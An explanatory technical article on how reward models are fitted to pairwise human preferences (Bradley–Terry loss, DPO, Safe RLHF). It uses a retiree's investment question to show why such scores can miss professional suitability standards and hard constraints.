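# Reward models learned from pairwise human rankings, and what they miss in specialised domains

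## What is a reward model, and what makes a response suitable?

A reward model takes a prompt and a candidate response and outputs one number, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers of AI assistants train it on preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label marking which one a person judged better. They then use the scores to train another language model or to choose among that model's answers. Training a model with these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

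People ask these assistants medical, financial and legal questions. Each of these professions has its own standards for good advice, and many of those standards depend on facts about the person asking. A label that records only which of two answers someone preferred may contain very little information about those standards or facts.

### Why developers train on comparisons

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They also pointed out that making a model larger does not by itself make it better at doing what users want.

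A better objective is hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A designer could try to define success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, but a robot that maximises such a function often fails to do what the designer wanted. Demonstrations help only where people can perform the task themselves. Judging takes less skill, so someone who cannot do a backflip can still see which of two attempts looks more like one. In some tasks, people also found it easier to compare two attempts than to give either one an absolute score.

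Developers use reward models to save money. Reinforcement learning improves a system through trial and error, and it takes so many trials that paying people to watch them all would be too expensive. So developers collect a modest number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train the system on the model's scores. In the 2017 experiments, humans gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

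All of this assumes that people can recognise a good result. That is a fairly safe assumption for a backflip, but whether a reader can recognise good investment advice depends on what they think to check.

### From a prompt to a trained policy

Suppose a 68-year-old woman asks an assistant how to invest her savings. She says she is comfortable with risk and will need most of the money in 18 months. Her message is the prompt. The policy, the language model that writes the responses, produces two. Response A is fluent and recommends putting 80% of the money in stocks. Response B is plainer, and before recommending anything it asks how much cash she needs, exactly when she needs it, and whether any of it could wait.

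An annotator, a person who compares responses to produce training data, reads both and picks one. In the basic version of the method, the label records only that choice, not the reason for it or whether the annotator noticed the 18 months.

The developer gathers labels like this for thousands of prompts and fits the reward model to them, usually by treating the gap between two scores as a prediction of how likely people are to choose one response over the other. The fitted model can then serve in two ways:

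- In policy training, the policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely.
- In best-of-n selection, the policy stays as it is. It drafts n responses to a prompt, say 16, and the user sees the one with the highest score.

If annotators mostly chose responses like A, both routes will tend to produce more of them. Neither route includes a step to check the advice against the woman's circumstances.

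Early work on the method used video games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could also call two clips incomparable, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data. Most of the tasks needed five hours of human time or less, although the system never saw the game's own score. Five years later Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, and named the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which the researchers used to train a first version of the policy. The contractors also ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 preference pairs. The reward model learned from rankings on some 33,000 prompts. Annotators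 preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues were open about the limits of their preference data. Their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to save money, most comparisons were judged by only one annotator each. The annotators had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted, and they could not see where a response would end up. At one stage the researchers asked them to mark potentially harmful outputs, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. These limits matter little when the prompt asks for a short story about a bear at the beach, but a careful judge of a response to the woman with the savings would mainly want to know how she will use it.

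Developers still use comparisons, but they also train on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Language models now make some of the comparisons. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had two models choose between pairs of written justifications for investment advice, though for evaluation rather than training. No program can check whether a portfolio suits a retiree, so a score for that kind of advice still depends on a person's or a model's judgement of which response is better.

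### Suitability as a legal duty

Advice is suitable when, by the standards of the domain, it fits the recipient's circumstances, constraints and aims. Finance is the natural place to look for a precise definition, because suitability is a legal duty there.

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes rules for brokerage firms. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to have a reasonable basis to believe that a recommendation is suitable for the customer, given the customer's "investment profile". The profile covers age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, investment objectives, investment experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how readily the customer must be able to sell investments for cash) and risk tolerance, plus anything else the customer discloses. Under the rule, the product must suit at least some investors,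 the recommendation must suit this particular customer, and a series of trades must not be excessive together, even if each trade looks fine alone. A preference pair built from single responses cannot show that a series of trades is excessive.

The rule also requires a broker to gather enough information about the customer to judge whether something fits before recommending it. British law is more explicit. *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, the United Kingdom's amended version of an EU regulation it kept after leaving the Union, forbids a firm to recommend anything if it has not obtained the required information, or if nothing on offer is suitable. By that standard, response B's questions have to come before any recommendation, but an annotator with a few minutes per prompt could easily read them as a failure to answer.

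The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest replaces FINRA's rule for brokers' recommendations to retail customers, so it would govern a US broker advising the 68-year-old. *Regulation best interest*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), lists the same profile factors as FINRA's rule. The broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in the particular customer's best interest, and must not put its own interest ahead of hers.

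In the European Union, Article 25 of MiFID II, the main directive on investment services, imposes the duty. According to the text on the website of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, a firm must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation and objectives, and its recommendations must match the client's "risk tolerance and ability to bear losses". A directive that would have changed the suitability rules failed in the European Parliament on 12 November 2026, by 300 votes to 286 according to Legal 500's *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), so this wording remains in force for now.

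These rules bind brokers and investment firms. Whether they ever cover a general-purpose chatbot is a separate legal question, although under the British text a firm that advises through an automated system keeps the whole duty. Not every mention of "80% stocks" would count as a regulated recommendation, either. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-25* exempts general splits between stocks, bonds and cash from Rule 2111 if they name no particular security and come from an accepted allocation model whose assumptions are disclosed. Even where the rules don't apply, they describe in detail what a competent adviser, human or automated, has to consider.

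### Willing to lose and able to lose

The European wording separates risk tolerance from risk capacity, which people tend to conflate in everyday speech. Risk tolerance is a person's willingness to accept uncertain outcomes. Risk capacity is the ability to bear a loss, given income, savings, time horizon and need for cash. The 68-year-old has stated a high tolerance, but this doesn't raise her capacity, which is low. Suppose she has $300,000, with 80% in stocks, and needs $250,000 of it in 18 months. A 30% fall in the market would cut the total by 24% to $228,000, leaving her $22,000 short even if the rest held its value. Even a fall of about 21% would leave her with less than she needs.

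In the United States, FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 11-25* combines willingness and ability under one term, defining risk tolerance as a customer's "ability and willingness to lose some or all of" the original investment. The trade publication ThinkAdvisor (2013) called this unfortunate, since most people take risk tolerance to mean willingness alone. Under FINRA's definition, a customer has high tolerance only if both are high, so the woman who says she is comfortable with risk would not qualify. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, treats willingness and ability separately and notes that ability is often the limiting factor. Two annotators could read the same prompt, apply different definitions in good faith, and disagree about which response suits the woman's risk tolerance.

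Even if the woman herself read both responses and preferred A, her preference alone would not make A a suitable recommendation from a broker. US rulings quoted in FINRA's 2012 notice hold that recommendations are "not suitable merely because the customer acquiesces" in them; they must match the customer's financial situation and needs. The law here treats what a person prefers and what suits her as separate facts, and RLHF directly measures only what people prefer.

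### Constraints, qualities and circumstances

In medicine and law, too, a well-written response can be unsuitable for a particular person. A contraindication is a fact about a patient that rules out a treatment that would be reasonable for someone else. For example, ibuprofen is an ordinary suggestion for back pain, but it is dangerous for someone with a history of bleeding ulcers. In law, an accurate, well-organised account of tenants' rights in California can mislead a tenant in Ohio. A reader could not detect either problem from the quality of the writing.

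Requirements affect the judgement of a response in different ways. A response that breaks a hard constraint is unsuitable, however good it is otherwise. Qualities such as clarity are matters of degree, and a reader can reasonably trade one against another. Other requirements depend on the reader, so a sentence that suits one person may not suit another.

| | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
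| Hard constraint | Money for a fixed, near-term need must be there on the date | No drug that the patient's condition rules out | No reliance on another jurisdiction's rules |
| Graded quality | Clear explanation of fees | Thorough account of side effects | Well-organised argument |
| Varies with the person | How much volatility to accept | Longer life against fewer side effects | Settle early or go to trial |

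The boundaries are not always clear. The woman's need for cash is specific to her, but once she has stated it, it works as a hard constraint on any plan. Not every item in an investment profile is a constraint, because FINRA says the importance of each factor varies with the facts of the case. Ross and Lo observe that reasonable advisers will disagree about the exact portfolio for a given client. There may be no single right portfolio for the 68-year-old, but some are clearly wrong, including one with 80% in stocks.

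An annotator who compares A with B has to fold all of this into one choice. A has the better prose and a definite answer. B has noticed the constraint. Trouble can enter in three separate places:

- The annotator may choose A, which is a flaw in the ranking.
- Annotators may choose B, and the reward model may still score A higher, which is a flaw in the model fitted to the rankings.
- A finished assistant may send the woman something like A, which is a flaw in its advice, and one that could have started in the rankings, in the reward model, or in some other part of training.

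Studies usually measure only one of these. Ross and Lo, for example, tested the advice of finished systems. They found that the investment allocations of several GPT models mostly followed the client's self-reported risk tolerance, but their experiment does not identify which stage of training produced this pattern.

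## How is a reward model fitted to pairwise rankings?

Preference labels aren't numerical, so developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices before they can turn labels into scores. Most use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, which serves as its score, and that people choose the stronger of two responses more often, but not always, just as a stronger chess player wins more often than a weaker one.

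### The formula and the loss

Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 point gives 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95%, and a deficit of 3 gives 5%. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) expresses the same relation as the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins being equal to the difference between the two scores.

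Training also needs a measure of how badly the current scores fit the labels. For one preference pair it is

loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. It is about 0.05 if the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the other, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 3.05 if the chosen response scores 3 points lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the formula from maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Taking the logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum, which is easier to work with.

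### From a ranking to a training run

An annotator who ranks four responses P, Q, R and S from best to worst provides six pairwise comparisons: P beats Q, R and S; Q beats R and S; and R beats S. In general, a ranking of K responses gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, because each response is paired with K−1 others and each pair is counted once.

The labels from one ranking take little effort to collect, but they all come from one person's single reading of the responses. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, meaning that it matched the training pairs too closely and did worse on new ones. Each response appeared in up to eight pairs, so training adjusted the model to the same text repeatedly. The researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses, which also saved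 computing time because the model had to process each response only once.

The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns the list into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace that layer with a scoring head, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 70 billion parameters in this way. They took the score at the token that ends the response, by which point the model has processed the whole prompt and answer. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes an option that takes less computation, which is to freeze the language model and put a linear scoring head on top.

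Training uses gradient descent. For each batch of pairs, the program scores both responses in every pair, computes the loss, and moves each trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected. The strength is therefore 0.05 if the model gave the annotator's choice a probability of 95%, and 0.95 if it gave that choice only 5%.

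Bradley and Terry estimated one strength per player, whereas reward models use a large network. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, explain the difference by comparing reward models with a public leaderboard of chatbots. The leaderboard had 130 chatbots, each with more than 26,000 matches on average, enough to estimate a score for each. In reward modelling, annotators typically compare a given response only once, and the developer also needs scores for responses that nobody has compared, including everything the policy will write later. A network can provide these scores because it computes them from the text. A fact about the user that appears in neither the prompt nor the response therefore cannot affect the score.

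### Fitting 73 choices out of 100

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two responses to the woman with the savings, and 73 prefer A, the fluent answer with 80% in stocks. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so it is easy to try a few values:

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted share choosing A | Average loss per label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.67 |
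| 3 | 95% | 0.86 |

The loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(73/27), or about 1.0. At that gap, the 73 labels favouring A push the scores apart with a strength of 0.27 each, and the 27 favouring B push them together with a strength of 0.73 each, so both sides total 19.7 and cancel out. The 27 people who preferred B therefore limit A's lead without eliminating it.

Real datasets rarely contain 100 labels for one pair. With a single label in favour of A, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap widens. Gaps stay moderate in practice mainly because the same weights produce the scores for every pair. If annotators choose a confident answer over a clarifying question in about 73 of 100 similar cases, the best single gap for those cases is again about 1.0. Developers also stop training early. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley–Terry models on the data only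 once, because further passes led to overfitting.

Even a perfectly fitted reward model will mispredict 27 of these 100 choices. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models picked the preferred response in 72.4% of comparisons by annotators whose labels were in the training data, and in 69.6% of those by other annotators.

### No score marks an acceptable response

Now add 10 to the score of A and 10 to the score of B. Their difference stays the same, and so do the predicted choice and the loss. This holds for any constant c, and c can be different for every prompt:

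(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot determine c(x), however many of them a developer collects.

This matters a great deal for suitability. Suppose a 30-year-old man with a secure job is investing for a retirement 35 years away. He receives two responses that both recommend 80% in stocks, which may well suit him. The 68-year-old woman also receives two responses that recommend 80% in stocks, which does not suit her. In each pair, one response explains the plan more clearly and 73 of 100 annotators prefer it, so the fitted gap is 1.0 both times. Scores of 3 and 2 for the man's responses and −4 and −5 for the woman's would fit the labels perfectly, but swapping the two pairs of scores would fit just as well. Expert annotators wouldn't change this, because a financial planner who sees that both of the woman's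 responses are dangerous still has to pick one.

The data don't fix a zero point for the scores, so researchers who want one have to choose it. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to add up to zero. *ProReviewer* (2026), which ranks AI systems that review scientific papers, anchors its scale at 1000, much as chess ratings do. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the example answers written by contractors averaged 0. A positive score therefore means that a response scored higher than the average contractor-written answer. But the same shift applies to the whole model and is based on an average over every kind of prompt, so we can't tell from the score whether a response to the 68-year-old is as good as a competent adviser's.

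A raw score from a working reward model can mean little. Wang and colleagues ran their best reward model on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The scores ranged from −33.5 to about 2.65, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the better one as the worse one.

Comparisons across prompts would help a little. If annotators also judged whether one answer to the young man was better than one answer to the woman, a single constant for the whole dataset would replace the separate ones, though there would still be no score above which an answer counts as good enough. Sun and colleagues found that comparisons across prompts produced better reward models than comparisons within them, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. However, the labels in those experiments came from existing reward models, and it is less clear what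 a person would mean by preferring a pension plan to a recipe.

### What the size of a gap means

The gap between two responses' scores measures how consistently people chose one over the other. Sun and colleagues explain that this assumes each response has one true score, each annotator deviates from it in a personal way, and the differences between those deviations follow a bell-like curve of fixed width. That width is in effect the unit of measurement. If the developer hires annotators who agree more, perhaps because their instructions are clearer, the gaps grow even though the responses are the same.

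Annotators can agree more consistently about a trivial difference than about an important one. Suppose two responses to the 68-year-old are identical except for one glaring spelling mistake, which costs her nothing, and 99 of 100 annotators prefer the clean version. The reward gap is ln(99/1), about 4.6. Suppose another two differ in whether they respect her 18-month deadline, and missing it could leave her $22,000 short. If only 60 of 100 annotators prefer the response that respects the deadline, since many of the others didn't notice, the gap is ln(60/40), about 0.4.

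A reward model can fit the rankings well even if annotators weighed the wrong things. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses annotators who attend to only part of what separates two responses and otherwise fall back on habits, such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers. If the habit is systematic, Bradley–Terry scores can represent it perfectly. The fitted scores then reflect the habit as well as the difference that annotators attended to, and where the habit outweighs that difference, the wrong response gets the higher score.

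The model cannot fit some patterns of choice exactly, because it requires the gaps between scores to add up. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C must be about 2, and 88% should prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores reproduces all three results, and training produces scores that only approximate them. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, that people's preferences can even be circular when choices are complex.

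### Ties and strengths of preference

The basic formula does not allow for ties. Developers can count a tie as half a win for each side, as *ProReviewer* does, which pulls the two scores together. They can also forbid ties or discard them. Wang and colleagues did both. They made annotators choose a side, to discourage noncommittal answers, and collected three to five judgements for most pairs. They then averaged the three most similar judgements and dropped the 22% of pairs where the rounded average was zero.

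Like any other gap in scores, a tie does not show whether the responses are good, since two responses can tie whether both are excellent or both are terrible. Wang and colleagues let annotators report the latter case by choosing "Neither response is valid", for example when both responses to a question about the time in Singapore are wrong. These votes contained the information about acceptability that a comparison lacks, but the researchers excluded them from the preference data because the Bradley–Terry loss cannot use them.

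Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer a response. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Wang and colleagues kept them, with 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better, and compared three losses:

- The regular loss ignores the strength.
- The margin loss subtracts the strength from the gap before applying the sigmoid, so a response labelled "much better" has to lead by well over 3 points before the loss becomes small.
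- The scaled loss multiplies the regular loss by the strength, as if each "much better" pair appeared three times in the data.

On RewardBench, the regular and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When the researchers started from a model they had already trained on ratings, the regular, margin and scaled losses scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7, respectively. The scaled loss's lead is small, and the researchers also used RewardBench results to choose among training checkpoints, so the lead may be partly luck.

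In principle, though, strength labels can change which response scores higher. Suppose that across many similar pairs, 60 annotators find A slightly better because it reads well, and 40 find B much better because they noticed the deadline. With the regular loss, A scores higher by ln(60/40), about 0.4. The scaled loss gives each label for B three times the weight, so B scores higher by ln(120/60), about 0.7.

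Whether this happens depends on what "much better" means to the annotators. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to use it when only one answer was correct, but also for major differences in readability and formatting. A label of 3 could therefore record a dangerous error or poor formatting. For the labels to reflect suitability, a developer would need instructions that tie the strength of a preference to the consequences for the user, and annotators who can judge those consequences.

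### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that most of this precision is unnecessary, because a developer who wants the best response only needs the reward model to put responses in the right order. Cubing every score would change the predicted percentages, but the top response out of 16 would stay the same.

One test of this idea replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with an ordinary classifier, which estimates separately for each response whether it won its comparison. The test included more than 12,000 experiments with six language models, and measured the quality of the response each reward model chose from 500. The classifiers usually did better, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The experiments show that developers can do without the Bradley–Terry formula. However, an existing reward model both labelled the comparisons and scored the chosen responses,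 so the experiments do not test whether the resulting order matches anyone's legal or medical standards.

The argument holds up well for best-of-n selection. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for this use. It also proves that such a model can do worse than a less accurate one in RLHF. Reinforcement learning depends on the sizes of the differences between scores, so the policy has little to learn from scores that are in the right order but almost equal. The sizes also matter when training penalises moving away from the original policy, because a larger difference in score then justifies a larger move.

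Best-of-n selection also always returns something. If all 16 drafts put most of the woman's money in stocks, she will get the best of 16 unsuitable plans even if the ranking is perfect. An investment firm under the British rule must recommend nothing if no plan is suitable. To do the same, an assistant needs a threshold below which it asks a question, declines or passes the case to a human. A developer also needs a threshold to remove bad answers from a training set.

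*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) states that a single Bradley–Terry score is not the probability that a response is correct, and that uses such as safety gating need an extra calibration step. That step needs a different kind of label, in which someone judges a response on its own. If the hidden constants vary between prompts, a single cut-off for raw scores won't work, so the calibration has to take the prompt into account.

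*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) instead builds the threshold into the reward model. Annotators may reject all the candidates, and the model treats "none of these" as another option with a score of zero. A positive score then means that a response is better than nothing for that prompt. This supplies the missing zero point, but that point depends on what annotators would accept. If they overlook the 18 months, the stock-heavy plan will score above zero.

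Ratings are another way to get an absolute scale. Wang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best one scored 93.0 on RewardBench, slightly above the 92.7 of the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch, and developers can filter responses directly by its scores. So training on ratings instead of comparisons need not reduce accuracy, at least on general prompts, although the ratings still depend on the annotator's judgement of what is helpful.

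A developer can sometimes avoid the threshold by including a safe fallback among the candidates, such as Response B, which asks questions. If the reward model scored B above every unsuitable plan and below every suitable one, the developer could use the highest-scoring response. But this relies on annotators ranking B above a confident bad answer, and in the worked example 73 out of 100 ranked the bad answer higher.

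### Direct preference optimisation

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), was introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in 2023 and uses the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

The method starts from the version of RLHF that penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point, with a number β setting the strength of the penalty. For this version, mathematics gives the ideal policy exactly: take the starting probability of each response, multiply it by e to the power of (score/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

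r(x, y) = β ln(new probability of y / starting probability of y) + a constant for prompt x

The constant comes from the rescaling and is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate score, only the policy's own probabilities:

loss = −ln σ(β ln(new / starting probability of the chosen response) − β ln(new / starting probability of the rejected response))

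DPO training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting policy. DPO works because comparisons do not fix a zero point for reward, so it cannot supply one. It also treats the strength and meaning of preferences as an ordinary reward model does, and Wang and colleagues could adapt all three of their losses to DPO.

They found that on each of three benchmarks, none of these versions beat policies trained with their reward model and reinforcement learning, although the DPO runs took a quarter of the computing time of the best reinforcement learning run. Sun and colleagues point out that a developer without an explicit reward model also finds it hard to choose among several drafts when a user asks a question.

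## Can a score learned from comparisons enforce a hard constraint?

The 68-year-old's need for $250,000 in 18 months is a hard constraint, but a Bradley–Terry reward model can only lower the score of a response that violates it by a finite amount, and other features of the response can offset that penalty.

### How a rule becomes a price

Suppose annotators compare many investment plans for the woman with the same mediocre reference answer. Plans that keep her cash safe beat it 75% of the time, while otherwise similar plans that put the cash at risk beat it 40% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the compliant plans score ln(75/25), or 1.10 points, above the reference, and the others score ln(60/40), or 0.41 points, below it. The penalty for breaking the constraint is the difference between the two scores, about 1.5 points.

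A non-compliant response that gains more than 1.5 points from other qualities will therefore outrank a compliant one that lacks them. Suppose a clearer layout alone would win 69% of comparisons, which is worth about 0.8 points, and a more complete answer alone would win 71%, which is worth about 0.9. If these gains add up, a plan that has both but risks the woman's cash scores 0.2 points higher than a safe plan that has neither.

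The penalty for violating a constraint grows as more annotators agree. If 99% of them choose the compliant one of two otherwise identical plans, the penalty is 4.6 points, and at 99.9% it is 6.9. Only unanimity implies an unlimited penalty, and even then the penalty is still finite when training stops.

A finite penalty can enforce a hard constraint if it exceeds the most a response could gain from its other qualities. If those qualities together could move a score by at most 6 points, a penalty of 7 would put every violating plan below every compliant one. Developers rarely know that range, though. A neural network could also learn to ignore layout when a plan misses the deadline, instead of adding up the qualities. But it would have to learn this from pairs in which annotators preferred a clumsy plan that met the deadline to a polished one that missed it.

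### Why the penalty comes out too small

Many annotators will not notice the violation. Suppose 95% of those who notice that one plan misses the deadline choose the compliant plan, and those who don't notice split evenly between the two plans. If everyone notices, the learned penalty for the violation is 2.9 points. If only one in five notices, 59% choose the compliant plan and the penalty drops to about 0.4.

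*Attention Limited Reward Learning* models the log-odds of choosing one response over another as a habit term plus an attention factor multiplied by the true difference in value. A nearly even vote can then mean that two responses are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that is hard to see. The paper proves that, under this formula, comparisons alone cannot separate true value, attention and habit. For any set of votes and any proposed true values, some combination of habit and attention would explain the votes, so a larger network or more labels of the same kind will not resolve the ambiguity.

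The paper also proves that the information in each label scales with the square of the attention annotators give to the difference between responses. If they attend to a difference a tenth as much, the minimum number of labels needed to tell which response is better rises about a hundredfold.

When annotators compare some pairs more carefully than others, the fitted scores can rank responses in the wrong order even if the majority is right about every pair. Take three responses whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C have the same layout, so the difference between them stands out, and 88% of annotators prefer B. A looks different from both, so people compare it less carefully, and only 60% prefer it in each comparison. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B's large majority over C raises its score above A's, even though A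 won both of its comparisons.

These proofs depend on the formula, which the paper motivates with an economic theory of costly attention but does not derive from that theory. The evidence from real votes is modest. In 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, no single set of scores was consistent with the pattern of wins, but the best set lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. Mixing different prompts and voters could also have produced the mismatch. The paper recommends recording how long annotators take. In an experiment where 25 people judged the angles of rotated bars, their choices contained almost no information about the size of a difference, but average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences.

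Rare violations produce a weak penalty even if annotators are careful. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and in 20 of them exactly one plan breaks the constraint. If the compliant plan wins 18 of those 20, the implied penalty is ln(18/2), or 2.2 points, but with so few labels the plausible range runs from about 0.7 to 3.7. A reward model that ignored the constraint and got half of these pairs right would get 8 fewer right, lowering overall pairwise accuracy by 0.08 percentage points, which a developer watching that figure would probably not notice.

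Pairs in which both responses break the rule don't help either. The penalty lowers both scores equally and cancels out, so the reward model learns only about the responses' other qualities.

Comparisons contain the least information about a constraint when the policy almost always breaks it or almost never does, because few pairs then have one response that breaks it and one that doesn't. If a policy breaks the constraint in a fraction p of its responses, and the responses are independent, exactly one response breaks it in 2p(1−p) of the pairs. That is half the pairs when p is 50%, about 2% when p is 1%, and 18% when p is 90%. At 90%, both responses break the constraint in another 81% of pairs.

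### What a single score can express

Better data would raise the penalty, but there are some goals that no single reward can express. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied which ones in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. In their setting, an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. The reward is scalar (a single number) and Markovian (it depends only on the current state and action). They define a task as a ranking of all possible policies. A reward expresses the task if ranking the policies by their average total reward, with later steps counting for less, gives the same order.

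Their theorem on multiple objectives concerns an agent with several rewards, such as one for safety and one for helpfulness. A single reward can replace them only if the task is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of them with fixed weights. The task "maximise helpfulness, provided that average safety reaches a threshold" cannot be expressed this way, because only safety matters until the threshold is met and only helpfulness matters after that. Neither can "safety first, with helpfulness only as a tie-breaker". The exceptions are trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold.

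Skalse and Abate prove a similar limit for caution about risk. Someone might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the second averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a curve that flattens as the total rises, so that the eleventh point is worth less than the first. If each step's reward counts at least half as much as the one before, no step-by-step reward can reproduce such a curve over all possible sequences. It can only shift or rescale the original total, which leaves the agent's attitude to risk unchanged.

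A third kind of task concerns what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A reward can express this in one known environment, but no single reward does so in every environment. A liquidity requirement is similar because it concerns whether a client could sell her investments, not whether she does.

All of these results assume that the reward must rank every policy. If a developer only needs one particular policy to rank highest, a suitable reward always exists, provided that the policy is fixed and deterministic. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the imperfect ones matters.

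Text generation differs from Skalse and Abate's general setting because a reward model usually scores a complete response. The state is the prompt plus every token written so far, so each response follows its own path and the final score can depend on everything in it. Skalse and Abate mention this exception, noting that a reward can transform the total in any way when the environment branches like a tree. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, and proved that scores for whole sequences can express any nonlinear combination of a sequence's separate rewards.

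The limit on risk therefore does not apply to whole-response scores. Mathematically, a developer could also enforce a rule on each response with a score that equals the response's helpfulness if the plan keeps the woman's cash safe and −1,000 if it doesn't.

A score for whole responses cannot express some limits on the policy's overall behaviour, because training maximises the average score, weighting each response by its probability. Subramani and colleagues prove that no such score can express a goal like "produce this result at least half the time, and don't care beyond that". For the same reason, no score can express "break the rule in at most one conversation in 1,000, and then be as helpful as possible". Skalse and Abate's theorem on fixed weights still applies to any limit on an average. Subramani and colleagues also show that some safety-first rankings cannot be expressed even by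 a method that can assign any number to each policy as a whole.

Even a score of −1,000 for a violation doesn't enforce a hard constraint, because each 0.1% chance of a violation lowers the expected score by only one point. A policy that accepts that chance to gain two points of average helpfulness still scores higher overall. In practice most developers would be happy with a penalty that large, but they can't learn it from comparisons that imply a penalty of 1.5.

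### Separating cost from reward

The best-developed answer is to train two models. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to check each response against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The annotators then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer would rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal for harmlessness.

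The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a cost model, C, which should give higher numbers to more harmful responses. For each pair,

loss = −ln σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − ln σ(s₁ × C(more harmful)) − ln σ(s₂ × C(less harmful))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two safety labels, +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the cost of a harmful response above zero and the cost of a safe one below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary response on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of zero.

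That boundary supplies the zero point that ordinary comparisons lack. Suppose the woman receives two plans, both with 80% in stocks, and annotators mark both as unsuitable. The comparison alone cannot distinguish costs of 3 and 1 from costs of −1 and −3. The safety terms can, because they add about 0.4 to the loss for the first set and 4.4 for the second, so a pair in which both responses break the rule is now useful training data.

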